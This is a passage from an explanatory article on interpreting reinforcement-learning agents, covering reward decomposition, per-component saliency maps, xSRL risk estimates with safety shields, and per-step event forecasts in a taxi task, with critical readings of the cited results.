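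The separate parts show why. Moving up earns 15 points and rules out collecting any gold. After a wasted move, the treasure part still predicts about 14.9 points because the agent could go up next, and the gold part still predicts gold because the agent could go and collect it. If the gold part is 9, the wasted move totals 23.9, which is more than the 15 for moving up. But the two predictions assume different next moves, and the agent can make only one. It faces the same comparison at the next step, so it keeps wasting moves and collects nothing.

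Another method, a version of SARSA, learns the value of the policy with its random exploratory moves included. It did well in Cliffworld, but its estimates were misleading in the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues used for their user study. The agent had sometimes hit friendly units at random in training, so its estimates included large penalties for damaging them, even for many attacks on enemies. The trained agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. An aircraft's safety estimate learned this way would include the danger of random turns beside the zone, and so exaggerate the risk of the actual flight.

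Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated rocket. The HRA agent often did nothing and let the rocket crash, which avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Its estimate for the speed penalty was large and positive, although a penalty can never add points. A single total would have hidden this error. The researchers traced it to Adam, the training rule, which had produced small positive values early on. The error then grew because each estimate helps to set the target for others.

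### Parts of a reward are not always separate aims

Near the landing pad, the successful rocket agents chose their actions almost entirely to earn "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, in this case for slowing down and approaching the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues present this as a warning that the shaping rewards outweigh the real objective. They may be right, but a rocket that descends slowly is also less likely to crash, so the reward for slowing down is partly a reward for safety. A chart of the separate value estimates can't show whether the agent is neglecting safety or pursuing it through another part of the reward.

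The aircraft's rewards overlap in a similar way, because entering the zone in Mehmeti and colleagues' simulator ends the flight, so the aircraft also loses its reward for reaching the target. In the example above, a 10 per cent risk of this would lower the goal part for flying straight from 153 to about 138. Turning would then be better by 20 points on safety and by 12 on the goal. The agent would turn even without the safety part, although the danger is the only reason to turn. In CoinRun, where the coin is the only source of reward, the goal part would be the entire value estimate, and a split would not show that the agent avoids buzzsaws.

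Separate value estimates also require choosing how to split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function as a list of named components. A component named "safety" may not contain everything that makes the agent behave safely.

Comparing single actions creates another problem, because an agent can often correct a choice at the next step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* gives an example from Seaquest, the submarine game. Firing at once brings a reward, waiting brings a similar one a little later, and after that the predictions are the same. Likewise, an aircraft that flies straight for one step can usually turn at the next, so in a simulator without randomness, accurate estimates would show no difference in safety between turning and flying straight until the last chance to avoid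 the zone. Safety would then seem to have almost no influence on a flight that curves around the zone from beginning to end. Comparing longer alternatives, such as turning now versus flying straight for 20 steps, would show its influence much better.

### Which inputs affect each part

A saliency map can be made for each value estimate, or for the difference between two actions' values under that estimate. Suppose an aircraft agent has trained with zones and targets in many places. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from the choice beside the zone.

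| Change | Safety difference | Goal difference | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | −3 | +17 | Turn |
| Zone moved far away | 0 | −3 | −3 | Fly straight |
| Target moved to the other side | +20 | +3 | +23 | Turn |

In the table, the zone's position scores 20 for safety and 0 for the goal, while the target's position scores 0 for safety and 6 for the goal. Only the zone's position changes the action.

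Separate maps for safety and the goal can reveal effects that cancel out in a map of the total value, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If moving the aircraft one mile closer to the zone lowers the safety part by 4 points and raises the goal part by 4, the aircraft's position scores zero on the map of the total, but −4 on the safety map and +4 on the goal map.

Anderson and colleagues made maps of this kind by changing the properties of objects in their game, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording the effect on each part. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a Seaquest agent that learned to divide the reward into two parts on its own. In the gradient maps, one part responded mainly to refilling the submarine's oxygen and the other to shooting sharks. This split resembles one between safety and the goal, but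 the researchers assigned those meanings after seeing the maps.

Dividing the value doesn't remove the usual problems of saliency maps. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns points for filling holes and for hitting a gopher. The map of the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. Lu and colleagues call this a mistake because the score is a result of the reward, not its cause. But the network may have used the scoreboard, since the score can help predict future rewards. When the researchers also trained the agent to predict the immediate reward, the map of that prediction highlighted more relevant places, such as the ground and the farmer, though not precisely.

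### Adding risk estimates to a finished agent

Most existing agents have only one value estimate, and replacing it with separate ones can change the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simple version of their split agent performed worse than the standard one, and that it did as well across eight tasks only after they changed the training method. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs* reports that retrained Atari agents scored about as well as the originals. But a retrained agent is a new network, so its estimates may not explain the original agent's choices.

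Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, leave the policy as it is and train two new networks to predict its results. One estimates the future task reward and the other the future cost of breaking a safety rule:

Q_risk(s, a) = expected discounted sum of future safety costs

If each violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the safety estimate is the probability of a violation, reduced somewhat for delay. The published training formula omits the cost, presumably because of a misprint, so a network that always predicted zero would satisfy it.

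To summarise whole episodes, xSRL groups similar states and draws a graph with the groups as points and the agent's actions as arrows between them. Each point shows the average task value and risk. If the agent has one policy for the task and another for safety, each arrow also shows which policy chose most of the actions there.

These arrow labels are better evidence about priorities than the two estimates, because they record which policy chose the action. An ordinary agent has no such labels. The parts in Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents determine the choice, but an ordinary agent doesn't necessarily choose actions by adding the new task and risk estimates together. Those estimates describe the expected results of its policy, and it might take a low-risk action simply because that is the quickest route.

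Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on agents that steer towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. They compared the graphs with about 2,000 steps of behaviour for each of five agents. The graph predicted the action correctly 63 per cent of the time for the original agent without interference, but only 32 to 34 per cent of the time for the three agents with safety measures. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33 to 63 per cent. In their introduction, they report an error below 33.5 per cent, which is true of only one agent.

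The researchers also gave 270 people the two estimates alone, the graph alone, or both. Participants predicted the agent's action in a risky state, identified the reason for it, and judged whether the agent would succeed.

| | Estimates only | Graph only | Both (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, agents without safety measures | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers, agents with safety measures | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
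| Chose the safer of two agents | 70.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

(The last row averages the published results for three safety measures.)

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with the estimates works best. The graph clearly helped, but adding the estimates made little difference. The gain from 73.7 to 77.4 per cent is about 10 answers out of 270, and the paper reports no significance test. One of the separate results for the graph also doesn't fit the 73.7 average, so the real gain may have been larger.

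The risk estimate was more useful for repairing the agent. The researchers used it to find the states where the original agent was in most danger, then forced the agent to take harmful actions there. Doing this half of the time lowered its safety score by about 72 per cent. They then added a shield, which replaces any action whose estimated risk is above a chosen limit with one from a separate safety policy. The best version stayed safe under nearly the same attacks, and the original policy needed no retraining.

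This shows that the estimate can identify dangerous actions well enough to prevent many accidents. But the faults appeared under deliberate interference, and the agent might not make the same mistakes by itself. The comparison between repairs may also have favoured the winner, because its safety policy and the attacker came from the same earlier project, which had trained the safety policy to behave as differently as possible from an attacker.

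### When the agent expects each outcome

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues estimate the probability of each event at every future step, up to a chosen limit. This shows when an event is likely to happen, which a total risk or reward doesn't. They train estimates of how many times each event will happen over successively longer periods, then subtract each estimate from the next. If a taxi will refuel 0.1 times on average within four steps and 0.4 times within five, the probability that it refuels at the fifth step is 0.3.

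They tested this on a taxi that can run out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one move in ten. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for a delivery, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. The table shows when events are likely to happen, starting from two states that differ only in fuel level.

| | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
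| Refuelling | Only if traffic delays the taxi early on | Steps 4–12 |
| Collecting the passenger | Steps 4–5 | Steps 18–23 |
| Delivering the passenger | Steps 9–11 | Steps 23–29 |

At the lower level, the policy certainly plans to refuel first, and comparing the two levels shows exactly where the plan changes. Ruggeri and colleagues say that the policy prioritises refuelling at the lower level, but a fixed rule for when to refuel would produce the same two plans.

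The forecasts also show risks that the taxi accepts. In another state, it heads straight for the passenger despite a roughly 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east to refuel first also carries a considerable risk and takes longer, though an observer might have assumed it was the safe choice.

The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly, so the researchers could check their forecasts. The typical error was at most about 2.4 percentage points, but this overstates the forecasts' accuracy because most events have a probability near zero at most steps and are easy to predict. The largest errors were 12 to 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose and 21 to 78 for actions it rejected. Comparing actions requires forecasts for the rejected ones too, so some comparisons could be badly wrong. Training the forecasts took 5 million steps, ten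 times as many as training the policy.

### Checking the parts and testing the trade-off

An advantage of a separate safety estimate over an input map is that researchers can check it against what happens. If the estimate gives flying straight a 10 per cent risk of entering the zone, they can start 1,000 simulated flights from that state, make the aircraft fly straight for one step and then let the policy take over. If the estimate is accurate, 100 flights should enter the zone, give or take 20. A saliency score doesn't predict events, so simulated flights can't confirm it directly.

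The estimates don't show what information the agent relies on, though. An aircraft trained with a fixed zone could estimate its safety accurately from its own coordinates alone. Separate estimates for winning and losing points in Pong wouldn't have revealed that the agents were tracking the opponent's paddle. Input maps can suggest such dependencies for researchers to test.

Separate estimates also let researchers predict what an agent will do when its aims conflict. In the example beside the zone, turning is 20 points better for safety, so the agent should keep turning until the detour loses more than 20 points of progress. Researchers could run the detour test suggested for the robot and compare the loss of progress at which the agent switches with the safety difference at each step. If the two always match, the agent is giving safety the same weight throughout. If it will give up 40 points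 of progress early in the flight but only 10 near the exit for the same safety benefit, its priorities have shifted.
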